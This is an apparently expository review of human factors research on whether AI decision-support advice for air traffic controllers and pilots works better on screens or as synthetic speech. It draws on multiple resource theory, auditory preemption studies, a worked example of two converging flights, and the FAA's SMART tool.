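# Screens and Voice as Interfaces to AI Decision Support in Safety-Critical Control

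## What operators do, what AI advises, and how it reaches them

In supervisory control, a person monitors and directs a partly automated process and intervenes when needed. Air traffic controllers, airline pilots, drone supervisors, and operators of power stations and chemical plants all do this work. Many of them have decision support systems, which detect problems or recommend actions but leave the decision to a person. AI has begun to supply some of the recommendations. Operators may see the advice on a screen, hear it from a synthetic voice, or both. The choice of channel (sight or hearing) affects how soon operators notice the advice, how easily they can check it, and how they handle the rest of their job meanwhile. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from experiments with spoken instructions and alarms, some of them decades old, and only partly applies to AI advice.

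### The controller, the pilot and the drone supervisor

A controller in an en route centre, which handles aircraft cruising between airports, works at a radar display that shows each aircraft as a symbol labelled with its callsign, altitude and speed. The controller must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and does this mostly by radioing instructions to pilots. The pilot repeats each instruction (the readback), and the controller listens for errors, then checks on the display that the aircraft complies. Ohneiser's (2026) thesis, *Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions*, gives the rate of faulty readbacks as roughly one in a hundred. The figure is based on counts from the 1990s, but Ohneiser expects it still to hold because the basic mechanisms of radio control have not changed. Controllers can also send instructions as text over data link, mainly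 when they are not urgent.

Ohneiser observes that operators in aviation use sight mostly to acquire information and hearing mostly for spoken communication. Both senses are therefore already in use when an AI gives advice.

An airline pilot supervises more machinery and fewer people than an air traffic controller does. For most of a flight, the automation holds the course while the pilots set targets, watch the instruments, answer the radio and take over if something goes wrong. Near the ground, they also need to look out of the window. Head-down time, when a pilot is looking at cockpit displays instead of outside, is therefore a problem that a controller in a radar room does not have.

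A drone supervisor may have several aircraft in the air at once. Each carries out orders, such as flying to a new waypoint, by itself and reports back. The supervisor divides attention among maps, video and status messages, without the engine noise and motion that can alert an onboard pilot to a change. As in a cockpit or plant, good automation turns much of the job into watching for rare events, and the operator gets little practice at dealing with them.

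### A running example: two converging aircraft

Suppose Flight 421 is heading east and Flight 27 north, at the same altitude, on tracks that cross at a right angle. Both fly at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute, and both are 40 nautical miles from the crossing point. After *t* minutes, each is 40 − 8*t* nautical miles from that point, so they are √2 × (40 − 8*t*) nautical miles apart. That distance falls below 5 nautical miles, a common minimum for radar separation en route, after about four and a half minutes.

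An AI tool detects a conflict between Flight 421 and Flight 27 and advises the controller to turn Flight 421 right by 20 degrees, so that it passes behind Flight 27. In one version of the interface, the tool highlights both symbols on the radar display, draws the proposed track and prints "right 20°" beside the label of Flight 421. In the other, the controller hears, "Turn Flight four two one right twenty degrees to pass behind Flight two seven."

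If Flight 421 turns at once, the two aircraft come no closer than about 9.8 miles (ignoring the time the turn itself takes). Each minute of delay reduces that distance by about two miles, and after roughly two and a half minutes the same turn no longer preserves the minimum separation. Within that time the controller has to notice the advice, judge it, radio the pilot and hear the readback. The spoken advice lasts five to six seconds at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. That is a small part of the time available, so in a case like this any advantage of screen or voice over the other has to come from helping the controller notice the advice, understand it and spot a mistake in it.

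### Presentation, reply and initiative

The phrase "voice interface" combines three separate design choices. The first is whether the system shows its advice, speaks it, or does both. The second is whether the operator uses a keyboard, mouse, touch or speech to accept the advice or ask about it. The third is whether the system gives advice unprompted or waits for a request.

Designers can combine these freely. A controller could read the advice about Flight 421 and say "accept", or hear it and press a key. The tool could also give no advice until the controller selects the aircraft and asks for options. Some existing assistants use less obvious combinations. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews a cockpit prototype called FETA, which tracks the pilot's eyes. If the pilot has not looked at the airspeed indicator for an abnormally long time, FETA plays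 a spoken alert such as "check speed", and the pilot responds by looking at the indicator.

Comparisons go wrong when they confuse who starts an exchange, how the advice is delivered, and how the controller replies. An unprompted message interrupts whether it is spoken or appears in a window that covers part of the radar picture, while a spoken answer to a question the controller has just asked may hardly interrupt at all. If an experiment compares unprompted speech with text that people open when they are ready, the result may reflect who started the exchange more than whether the advice was spoken or written. Similarly, speech recognition may save a controller some typing, but that is not evidence that spoken advice would serve the controller better.

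In jobs that rely on radio, presenting advice silently does not make the working position any quieter. Even if the advice about Flight 421 appears as text and the controller accepts it with a key, the controller will usually still have to speak the instruction to the pilot and listen to the readback.

### What a display and a voice can carry

A message on a display stays there, so the controller can finish a radio call, look at the proposed turn, look away and come back to it, and can read its parts in any order. A display also shows space directly. A line drawn from Flight 421 shows where the turn leads and whether a third aircraft is in the way. But the controller has to look at the display to get the message. A mark at the edge of a large screen can go unseen for some time, and in a cockpit, pilots have to look away from the window to read a display.

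Speech can be heard wherever the listener is looking, but the words come in a fixed order at the speaker's pace, and the listener can't recover missed words unless the system can repeat them. The controller has to remember "four two one" and "right twenty degrees" while finding the aircraft on the screen. A pilot may call in the middle of the sentence, and two voices at once are much harder to follow than two labels side by side. Multiple resource theory holds that two tasks interfere less when they draw on different mental resources, such as sight and hearing. This is a reason to favour speech for people who are busy looking at something, but controllers are also busy listening.

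Text that stays on the screen can become outdated. After three minutes, "right 20°" would still be legible beside Flight 421 but would be wrong unless the system had recalculated or removed it. Spoken advice leaves nothing outdated on the screen, though the controller may still remember it.

Displays and sound can each present information in several forms. On a display, graphics are good at showing where things are and how they relate, while text gives exact values and names. A tone is short and hard to miss, but operators must learn its meaning in advance, and it can convey little beyond the fact that something has happened. Speech takes longer but can name the aircraft and the action. Sonification, which represents data continuously through non-speech sound, is another form. An experiment that compares speech with the same words in text changes only the sense and the timing. Comparing speech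 with a line on a map also changes the form of the message, so any advantage may come from the map.

Convention also affects the choice between screen and voice. Ohneiser notes that visual cues for guiding attention in aviation usually contain text, such as advisories for controllers, while sound usually conveys very important information, such as altitude during landing or an alert that two aircraft may be getting too close. Routine advice in a synthetic voice would compete with the radio and might weaken the association between an unexpected sound and danger.

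### Measuring awareness, workload and response time

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. These three levels come from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, whose *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) treats attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness. The choice of channel affects both. In the running example, a controller with full awareness has seen that the two aircraft are at the same altitude, understands that their tracks conflict, and expects them to lose separation in four and a half minutes. The bare instruction to turn Flight 421 contains none of this, so a controller could carry it out correctly without knowing about the conflict.

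Two common techniques test awareness by questioning people during a simulation. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the displays and asks about the situation just before the freeze, such as an aircraft's altitude. The score is the percentage of correct answers. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running with the displays visible, and the experimenter measures how long the person takes to answer.

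SAGAT and SPAM can give different results. A controller who has forgotten an altitude but knows exactly where to find it loses a point under SAGAT but answers quickly under SPAM. This could bias a comparison of screens and speech. People can leave information on a display until they need it but must memorise what they hear, so speech might score higher under SAGAT because it puts more burden on memory. If the experimenter asks SPAM's questions aloud, they compete with the radio and with any spoken advice. Researchers also use questionnaires after the run, which don't interrupt the work but record only what people believe about their own awareness.

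Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the operator can give. In the best-known measure, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental, physical and temporal demand, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. The Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) uses only a single rating on a five-point scale. Despite its name, ISA is also retrospective. Ohneiser describes it as covering the previous five minutes and warns that ratings from both measures can be skewed towards recent or intense moments.

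A more objective method gives people a secondary task, such as mental arithmetic, to do whenever the main job leaves them time. The more they get done, the more capacity they had to spare. How the secondary task is presented matters, because a task read from a screen will probably suffer more from advice in text than from advice in speech.

Response time here runs from the start of a message to the operator's first action on it. For text, it includes the time before the operator notices the message, which may be most of the total. For speech, it includes the time the sentence takes to say. In the sentence about Flight 421, the words "right twenty degrees" are complete only after about three seconds, and a controller who waits for the end takes another two or three seconds. Starting the clock at the end of the sentence instead of the beginning would therefore make responses to speech look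 more than five seconds faster, even if operators behaved the same way.

One measure can improve while another gets worse. An operator can respond fastest to the advice about Flight 421 by following it without looking for other traffic, but this reduces awareness. Checking carefully improves awareness but slows the response and adds to workload.

Small trials of cockpit assistants show similarly mixed results. Causse and colleagues report that when five professional pilots flew landings in an Airbus A320 simulator with FETA, its spoken alerts drew more visual attention to the instruments. Workload and deviations from the correct speed rose slightly in the simpler scenarios, while heading accuracy and situation awareness tended to improve in the more demanding ones. HARVIS, an assistant that suggests when to abandon a landing, made seven pilots' decisions more accurate and timely but did not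 significantly reduce their overall workload. With so few pilots, the details could easily change in a larger trial, and neither trial compared speech with a screen, so the results don't show which is better. They do show why anyone claiming that an interface "improves performance" needs to specify the measure.

### AI support in aviation in late 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now uses AI advice nationwide to plan traffic, not to separate aircraft. Its tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to find likely congestion before it develops. Staff can then consider changes to schedules and routes hours or days ahead, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA began limited use around Washington, D.C., on September 21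 and announced the tool's expansion to all 22 en route centres on November 10.

SMART advises the controller at the radar display only indirectly. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and forward scheduling recommendations to the agency's Command Center in Virginia. From there the recommendations go to individual facilities, where local management decides whether to implement them. According to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), local controllers make that decision instead. In both accounts, controllers remain responsible for separation.

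The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a "planning layer" that gives controllers and aircraft operators a shared view of the airspace before flights depart. This is visual support for people with time to study it, and the fact sheet mentions no spoken output.

The early results are modest and concern efficiency. According to the FAA, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by November 10, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, and the figures do not measure the tool's effect on workload or awareness. On October 9, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They had also requested details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The nationwide expansion came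 50 days after the launch, and Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

Advice on the scale of minutes, as in Flight 421, is less settled. According to Ohneiser, some controllers already have decision support or conflict-probing tools, but speech recognition and synthetic speech remain rare at their working positions. The research prototypes for controllers that Causse and colleagues describe, CODA for en route control and APSARA for remotely operated towers, present their output mainly on screens. FETA, by contrast, gives voice alerts, and the review lists their possible interference with air traffic control radio among FETA's limitations.

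## How spoken and visual messages compete for attention

A pilot who hears "check speed" during a radio call has to follow two voices at once. Showing the alert on a screen would avoid that, but the pilot's eyes are busy too. Psychologists have two competing accounts of how a message affects the ongoing task, the continuous and usually visual job that an operator is doing when the message arrives. Multiple resource theory implies that this task suffers less if the message is spoken. The auditory preemption hypothesis implies that it suffers more, because a sound pulls attention away from a visual task more than a visual message would. Both accounts imply that people should deal with the message itself sooner if they hear it. Researchers call the job that the message creates the interrupting task, and most of the experiments below measure performance on both tasks.

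### The dimensions of multiple resource theory

How well people do two tasks at once depends partly on whether the tasks use the same mental processes. Christopher Wickens, the engineering psychologist behind the best-known version of multiple resource theory, found this by comparing more than 50 experiments. When the processes differed, making one task harder sometimes did the other no harm. *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (Wickens, 2008) explains that older theories couldn't account for this result because they treated attention as a single supply of mental effort, so a harder task of any kind would leave less for everything else.

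Wickens's model has four dimensions, and two tasks interfere more if they use the same resources on a given dimension. One dimension is the stage of processing. Perceiving and thinking draw on one set of resources, while choosing and carrying out an action draw on another. A controller studying the radar picture can press a key more easily than study a second picture.

The code of processing is either spatial or verbal. The angle at which Flight 421 and Flight 27 converge is spatial, and the instruction "right twenty degrees" is verbal. The distinction applies to perception, memory and action, so moving a mouse is a spatial response and speaking is a verbal one. A controller can therefore click "accept" while talking to a pilot, but cannot say it at the same time.

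In Wickens's model, the channel, or modality, is either sight or hearing, and this distinction applies only to perception. Once the controller has read or heard "right twenty degrees", remembering and judging it use the same resources in either case.

The remaining dimension divides vision into focal and ambient. People use focal vision, mostly at the centre of gaze, to read text and recognise symbols. Ambient vision covers the whual field and supports the sense of orientation and movement, which is why drivers can glance down at a display and still hold their lane. Ambient vision probably helps controllers in a radar room much less, because they need focal vision to read both the callsigns and altitudes and any written advice.

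Tasks that use different resources can still interfere with each other. Wickens notes that sight and hearing share some general perceptual resources, and that someone who listens to one sentence while reading another is doing two verbal tasks. Fougnie, Cockhren and Marois argue in *A common source of attention for auditory and visual tracking* (2018) that people draw on a shared source of attention even when they track one thing by ear and another by eye. Using speech therefore reduces competition with a visual task but does not eliminate it.

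### Calculating the interference for Flight 421

Wickens put the theory into computational form in 2002, in *Multiple resources and performance prediction*. Horrey and Wickens, in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness* (2003), give the calculation step by step. Predicted interference is the sum of a demand term and a conflict term:

*I* = Σ(*aᵢ* + *bᵢ*) + Σ*cᵢⱼ*

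Here *aᵢ* is the ongoing task's demand on resource *i*, and *bᵢ* is the interrupting task's demand on it. An analyst scores each demand as 0 (none), 1 (some), 2 or more. The second sum runs over every pair in which the ongoing task uses resource *i* and the interrupting task uses resource *j*. The coefficient *cᵢⱼ* is 0 if people can use the two resources together perfectly and 1 if they cannot use them together at all. Only two simultaneous spoken replies get a 1. Before adding the two terms, Horrey and Wickens rescale each to run from 0 to 1 across the combinations they are comparing.

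Suppose the controller is watching the radar picture (focal vision, demand 2) and working out where aircraft are going (spatial thought, demand 2). The advice about Flight 421 has a demand of 1 to read or hear, 1 to think about in words, and 1 to accept with a key. These scores are illustrative. Horrey and Wickens developed the coefficients below for driving, and the calculation assumes that each coefficient stays the same if the two tasks swap resources.

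| What the controller is already doing | Reading the advice | Hearing the advice | Thinking about its words | Pressing a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the radar picture | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Working out tracks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hearing a readback | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Checking the readback's words | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The top two rows apply while the controller is only watching and working out tracks. Printed advice gives a conflict of 3.6 and spoken advice 3.0. Total demand is 7 in both cases, so without rescaling the predicted interference is 10.6 for printed advice and 10.0 for spoken advice. Spoken advice is predicted to interfere less, as the theory would suggest.

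A pilot may be reading back an instruction when the advice arrives. If the controller is listening and paying little attention to the display, only the bottom two rows apply, and speech conflicts more than text (3.6 versus 3.0). If the controller is doing everything at once, all four rows apply and the conflict is 6.6 for both, so on these numbers the radio removes the whole advantage of speech.

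The demand scores can affect the totals even more than the radio does. Horrey and Wickens gave a telephone number a total demand of 3 when drivers read it on a display close to their line of sight, and 6 when they heard it. Spoken advice might deserve a similar increase, since the controller has to catch the words as they are spoken. Scoring it 2 for hearing and 2 for verbal thought raises the unscaled total for the watching controller from 10.0 to 12.0, compared with 10.6 for the screen. An analyst can therefore use the same matrix and get a higher total for either speech or the screen, and Horrey and Wickens acknowledge that choosing the values takes some expertise.

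Horrey and Wickens tested the model on 25 people in a driving simulator, with three kinds of road and three ways of presenting telephone numbers. Predicted interference accounted for 85% of the variation in how much the second task slowed people's responses to the numbers. (Wickens later reported 92% for the same experiment, using a slightly modified formula.) Predicted interference accounted for 98% of the variation in responses to sudden hazards, but that figure rests on three data points, which can easily fall close to a straight line by chance. The figure for lane keeping was 2%. Horrey and Wickens think drivers maintained their steering at the expense of the other tasks, and Wickens adds that ambient vision helped them stay in lane.

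*A Computational Multiple Resource Theory Approach to Modeling Dual-Task Interference in VR* (El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) also supports the conflict term. In the study, 39 people tracked a visual target in virtual reality while doing a task with digits. Demand and conflict together predicted the interference better than demand alone, and adding a penalty for the visual angle between the tasks improved the prediction further.

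Even a well-fitted model of this kind only ranks interfaces, so a designer cannot use it to judge whether the better one is good enough. Wickens also limits the theory to overload, when the combined tasks demand more than the person can give. In a quiet sector, a controller with capacity to spare should manage with either channel.

### Two ways for a sound to take over

Auditory preemption is a claim about how much each task suffers, which the formula does not show because it gives only the total interference. A controller might handle the advice about Flight 421 perfectly but miss a climbing aircraft elsewhere, or watch the traffic well but misread the advice.

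Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt, in *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources* (2005), distinguish two forms of auditory preemption. Onset preemption happens when a sound starts, because that captures attention more strongly than a change on a display does, which is why designers use sound for alarms. Strategic preemption comes later and is closer to a choice. People keep listening to a spoken message because, unlike text, it will be gone if they turn away. If a controller heard spoken advice to turn Flight 421, onset preemption would interrupt their scanning at the word "turn". Strategic preemption would then keep them repeating "four two one, right twenty" for several seconds when they needed to check the other traffic.

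Resource theory and preemption both predict that speech will improve performance on the interrupting task. If the ongoing task is visual, resource theory predicts that speech will also improve performance on that task, while preemption predicts that speech will worsen it. If speech worsens performance because people have to keep the message in memory, longer messages should do more harm because they are easier to forget.

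In his 2008 article, Wickens treats preemption as an allocation problem that the theory has yet to explain, not as a refutation of the theory. Speech could lower total interference and still shift more of what remains onto the ongoing task. This account is coherent, but it makes the theory hard to test on the ongoing task alone, because separate resources would explain better performance with speech and allocation would explain worse performance.

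### Digits by ear and by eye

Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt tested the two predictions against each other on 36 paid undergraduates. Throughout each trial, participants used a joystick to keep a wandering cursor on target, a simplified version of steering a vehicle. About every ten seconds, at unpredictable moments, they received a telephone number of 4, 7 or 10 digits and had to say it aloud immediately, as if dialling by voice. They were told to treat both tasks as equally important. Each participant did nine three-minute trials, each with a different layout. In one layout the numbers were spoken. In the others they appeared on a screen, either on top of the tracking display or up to 45 degrees of visual angle away from it.

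The main comparison was between spoken digits and digits shown beside the tracking display, 7.5 degrees away. People began responding after 0.62 seconds to speech and 0.90 seconds to the displayed digits, and the gap was widest for the shortest numbers. The paper does not state whether the clock for speech started at the first digit or the last. Even four spoken digits take more than a second at an ordinary pace, so either the clock started after the speech did or people began repeating the number while they were still hearing it. The 0.28-second difference is good evidence that people started responding sooner to speech, but not that they received the whole message sooner.

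Tracking got worse when numbers were spoken. Participants moved the joystick more just after a spoken number arrived, and their tracking error was 10% larger while they were repeating the number. The pattern was the same whether digits were superimposed on the tracking display or shown beside it, so eye movements do not explain the slower responses to text. Longer numbers did not disrupt tracking more than shorter ones. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the start of the sound had drawn participants' attention away from tracking, rather than participants keeping their attention on the message.

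The timing only partly fits that conclusion. The extra joystick movement came at the onset, but the 10% error came during the reply. Everyone replied aloud in every condition, so speaking cannot account for the difference. But people who saw the digits could read them off as they spoke, while people who heard them had to recall them. Recall might explain some of the 10%, although ten digits should then have raised the error more than four did. Repeating a number immediately is also an easy test of memory for a message. Helleberg and Wickens (2003) used a harder one in *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance*, where they asked flight instructors to fly according to messages of various lengths.

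### How far away the text is

The same experiment gives the clearest evidence on the effect of a display's position. As the digits moved further from the tracking task, people responded to them more slowly and tracked less accurately. With the digits 15 degrees away, people already did worse at both tasks than with speech. Tracking had been less accurate with speech than with closer digits, but it was now more accurate with speech because people had to look away from the tracking task to read the digits.

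Between 15 and 32 degrees, each extra degree of separation between the displays added about 2.5 units of tracking error. Beyond 32 degrees, where people had to turn their heads as well as their eyes, each degree added about 5. Across the whole range, tracking error rose by 70% while performance on the digits fell by only 30%, even though people were told to give both tasks equal weight. Tracking also suffered less with the digits to the right than with the digits below. Wickens and colleagues advise keeping displays within 25 to 30 degrees of each other.

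At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, 15 degrees is about 16 centimetres and 30 degrees is about 35. If a controller is already looking at Flight 421, the advice "right 20°" beside its label appears well within 16 centimetres of where they are looking. The same words are much further away if the controller is looking at a corner of a large radar display, or if the tool shows its advice on a second monitor. Text on a screen can therefore be better or worse than speech, depending on where the controller is looking when it appears.

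The result applies more directly to a pilot steering by hand than to a controller. In a tracking task, as in steering by hand, error builds up whenever attention lapses, even for a fraction of a second. A controller does not steer continuously, and aircraft on a radar display hold their courses while the controller looks elsewhere. For a controller, missing a change matters more than reacting a little late to it, and the experiment did not measure missed changes.

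### Airline pilots interrupted before a descent

Latorella (1998), in *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance*, had fourteen airline pilots fly approaches in a simulator resembling a Boeing 737. Their procedure before the descent included listening to a 45-second recording of airport information and reading a status page on the flight computer. During one of these tasks, air traffic control told them to enter an approach into the computer. The instruction came as either a recorded voice or text over data link, so Latorella could compare all four combinations of a heard or read task with a heard or read interruption.

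| Ongoing task | Instruction | Time to acknowledge | Further time to begin | Errors in the new entry | Errors in the procedure | Time for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Voice | 11.9 s | 12.0 s | 0.14 | 0.96 | 91.0 s |
| Listening | Text | 14.7 s | 23.7 s | 0.25 | 0.29 | 81.9 s |
| Reading | Voice | 7.9 s | 10.2 s | 0.43 | 0.39 | 87.9 s |
| Reading | Text | 9.9 s | 11.0 s | 0.11 | 0.21 | 82.4 s |

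The error columns give the average number of errors per interruption. Pilots who heard an instruction while listening to the recording made about one error (0.96) in the procedure they had been doing, at least twice as many as in any other combination. (One sentence in the paper's discussion attributes the peak to voice interrupting a visual task, but the averages contradict it.) Resource theory predicts this peak for two streams of speech, but the recording also kept playing, so pilots may have missed part of it.

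Other results fit the theory less well. Pilots made more errors in the new entry when the instruction and the ongoing task used different senses, and they made the most when a spoken instruction interrupted their reading. They made the fewest errors of both kinds when a text instruction interrupted their reading, though under the theory the two should clash. Pilots acknowledged spoken instructions two to three seconds sooner than text, but individual times varied so widely that the difference was not statistically significant, even at Latorella's lenient threshold of 0.10.

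With voice, the whole set of tasks took about five to nine seconds longer. Latorella suggests that pilots could fit in a text instruction more efficiently because it stayed on the display. This may also explain the longest delay in the table. Pilots who received text while listening to the recording acknowledged it and then waited almost 24 seconds before acting, presumably to hear the recording out. Waiting is sensible for an instruction like Flight 421's turn, which can be delayed by about two and a half minutes, but it may not be for an urgent one.

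Some of these results resemble strategic preemption. They are poor evidence for onset preemption, because Latorella played a brief sound at the start of every text message to make the two kinds of interruption equally noticeable. Many designers would also add a sound to text messages on a data link display, which makes the study's comparison of speech and text more useful in practice.

### Simple alerts and pooled results

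If the onset of a sound captures attention, a plain tone should capture it just as a spoken sentence does. In *Simple Auditory and Visual Interruptions of a Continuous Visual Tracking Task*, Nees and Sampsell (2021) had 62 people follow a moving target and make a quick choice whenever a tone or an icon alerted them. Icons disrupted the tracking more than tones did. People also reported the lowest workload with tones, provided the room was not noisy. The study found no sign of preemption, and the results matched what resource theory predicts.

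The interruption affected tracking for about a second and a half, in which time an aircraft at 480 knots covers 0.2 nautical miles. An interruption that short matters little to a controller who has minutes to act, but it could matter to a pilot about to touch down. The alerts contained no words to remember and no advice to judge, so AI advice would likely affect tracking for longer.

A 2011 meta-analysis pooled 29 studies of simulated vehicle control. People did better on the interrupting task when they heard it rather than saw it, but their visual task of controlling the vehicle generally didn't benefit. Resource theory predicts that hearing the interruption helps the ongoing task and preemption predicts that it hurts, so the result falls between the two. Both effects might occur and cancel out, or the channel might have little effect on the ongoing task. An average over 29 studies can't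 distinguish these possibilities. The average also depends on which displays were sampled, since speech compares well with text 40 degrees away but not with text 5 degrees away. *Supporting Interruption Management and Multimodal Interface Design* (Lu, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) reports three meta-analyses of how the channel of an interrupting task affects performance.

Speech does not always impose less workload than text. In *Auditory, visual and bimodal data link displays*, by Steelman, Talleur and colleagues, people flying a simulator alone had to read back each instruction and then carry it out. They reported lower workload with text, or with text and speech together, than with speech alone.

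### The case against preemption

In a 2024 critical comment, one researcher re-examined the most-cited evidence for auditory preemption and found shortcomings in the founding studies serious enough to weaken their conclusions or rule them out. The researcher also argued that the laboratory results look roughly as they would if the channel made no difference to the ongoing task, since some small experiments would then show harm from sound and others a benefit by chance.

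Startle, the reflex that follows a sudden noise, may explain the cases where a sound clearly did disrupt people. It would account for the extra joystick movement in the 2005 experiment about as well as the sound capturing attention would. If hearing itself were the problem, every spoken message would disrupt people, whereas a designer could reduce startle with a quieter and more gradual sound.

Another possible explanation is the effort of producing speech. People often answer a voice aloud and a text message with a key, so an experiment that allows this changes the type of reply along with the channel. The 2005 experiment avoids the simple form of this problem because everyone spoke in every condition. The comment also raises the social demands of communicating with another person, who expects an answer. If those demands matter, a synthetic voice might disturb a controller less than a colleague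 or a pilot would, and findings from radio calls would overstate how disruptive spoken AI advice is. None of the experiments described here tested this.

There is also some evidence that a sound's meaning to the listener matters more than its mere presence. *Don't talk to me! Relevant sound disrupts visual search* (Röer, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) reports that people performed worse at searching a visual display when they heard sounds relevant to them, but not when they heard irrelevant ones. Advice about Flight 421 is meant to be relevant, so controllers could not count on being able to tune it out.

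The critique most weakens the general claim that a spoken message harms a visual task more than the same message in text. The direct support for that claim is a 10% increase in tracking error among 36 students, with text placed almost ideally, and the results of the larger experiment with simple alerts suggest the opposite. The critique does less to weaken the finding that people start on a spoken message sooner, which the 2005 experiment and the pooled studies both support. It does not weaken the finding on display distance, because that effect appeared among visual displays and does not depend on any theory about sound.

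Strategic preemption is harder to judge. The 2005 experiment found no evidence of it, but participants could say each number and then forget it. A controller who hears advice during a readback has to remember it until the pilot finishes, then find the aircraft and decide whether the turn is safe.

Resource theory predicts that speech has a modest advantage when a controller is watching traffic in a quiet moment, and an experiment with a radar-like task supports this. In *Not Now! Supporting Interruption Management by Indicating the Modality and Urgency* (2004), Ho, Nikolic and colleagues found that students directing simulated traffic did worse on visual side tasks when those tasks overlapped with the traffic, but no worse on auditory ones. The students sent instructions over data link and had no pilots to listen to. With a live radio, spoken advice is likely to compete with other speech,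 the one kind of interference that resource theory, Latorella's results with pilots and the worked example all point to.

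## Spoken and written instructions: length, memory and accuracy

Radio traffic can disrupt spoken advice even after it ends, because the controller then has only a memory of it. The closest evidence on how much this matters comes from experiments in which pilots received air traffic control instructions by voice or as text over data link. Text performed better in the most detailed experiment and voice in two others, and these results had as much to do with clipboards and missing alert sounds as with sight and hearing.

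### What happens when the voice stops

People keep a newly heard message in working memory, the small store for information in current use, by silently repeating the words. Without this rehearsal, the words are usually estimated to begin fading after about two seconds (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009, *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*). New speech can also overwrite them.

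A pilot who has lost part of a message can ask for it again. In 51 hours of radio recordings from five US en route centres, made in 2006, Prinzo and colleagues counted 112 requests to repeat or confirm something, about two an hour. In 39% of these the pilot wanted to confirm a single item, most often a radio frequency. A request takes up airtime, but at least the pilot knows that something is missing. A pilot who misremembers may not know, and about 4% of readbacks contained a wrong or transposed value. (Ohneiser's figure is nearer 1%. Prinzo and colleagues counted slang such as "nineteen zip" as an error, which may account for some of the difference.)

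The number of topics in a message seems to matter more than the amount of detail. Pilots left out more words when messages were more detailed, but mostly harmless ones such as "point" in a radio frequency, and wrong values did not become significantly more common. Wrong values became more common when controllers covered more topics, such as altitude and speed as well as heading. Prinzo and colleagues recommend no more than three topics per transmission. On this evidence, adding "to pass behind Flight two seven" to the advice about Flight 421 should do less harm than adding a change of altitude.

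Bürki-Cohen (1995), in *Say Again?*, tested longer messages on 24 airline pilots, who listened to recorded instructions containing three to five items, read them back and set the values on a mock control panel. The error rate rose with the number of items but never exceeded 4.2%. Hearing altitudes and frequencies in two forms, such as "one seven thousand, seventeen thousand", did not increase errors. A synthetic voice could easily give both forms, but the message would be longer. About a tenth of the errors with speeds came from confusing them with headings, which can have some of the same values.

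These pilots were not flying while they listened. Bürki-Cohen told the Flight Safety Foundation (1998) that they had done "remarkably well" for a test of unaided recall. Pilots who are controlling an aircraft as they listen remember far less.

### Timing the advice about Flight 421

The spoken advice to turn Flight 421 contains 14 words and lasts 5.6 seconds at 150 words per minute, the rate assumed so far. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, recommends only 100 words per minute for radio speech, and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, advises speaking even more slowly if the listener will write the message down. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute.

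Suppose the tool advises the controller to give Flight 421 two more instructions, each seven words long: "descend to flight level three three zero" (about 33,000 feet) and then "reduce speed to four five zero knots".

| Advice | Words | Heard at 150 words a minute | Heard at 100 words a minute | Read at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 14 | 5.6 s | 8.4 s | 3.5 s |
| Turn and descend | 21 | 8.4 s | 12.6 s | 5.3 s |
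| Turn, descend and slow down | 28 | 11.2 s | 16.8 s | 7.1 s |

Even 17 seconds is short compared with the two and a half minutes available for the turn, so memory is a bigger problem than time. At 150 words per minute, the voice finishes "right twenty degrees" after 3.2 seconds. If the other two parts follow immediately, the controller has to remember the turn for another eight seconds while hearing two more three-digit numbers. That is about four times as long as words last in memory without rehearsal, and it is hard to rehearse one number while listening to the next.

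The reading times assume that the tool prints the whole sentence. A label such as "right 20°, FL330, 450 kt" would take less time to read, although a rate for continuous prose is only a rough guide to how fast people read abbreviations and numbers. The reading times also exclude the time needed to notice and find the text.

A faster voice could close the gap. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a comparison of reading and listening rates, people understand speech well at up to 275 words per minute. At that speed the three-part advice would take about six seconds. But listeners can often work out a missed word in prose from its context, which they can't do with a missed digit in an altitude.

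### Flight instructors with voice, text or both

Helleberg and Wickens had 15 flight instructors fly a simulated single-engine aircraft alone, on seven flights of about 25 minutes each. At the start of each leg, the pilots received an instruction with two to six items, such as a heading, an altitude or a radio frequency. A beep announced each instruction, which came as synthetic speech, text on a display, or both. The pilots read the whole instruction back aloud and carried it out while watching for other aircraft outside. They could write on a clipboard except on the last flight, when they heard the instructions and had to rely on memory.

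| | Voice with notes | Text | Voice and text | Voice without notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the message read back wrongly | 10% | 3% | 4% | 20% |
| Time to spot another aircraft | 38 s | 30 s | 34 s | 36 s |
| Time looking at the instruments | 56% | 60% | 60% | not measured |
| Time looking outside | 19% | 22% | 22% | not measured |
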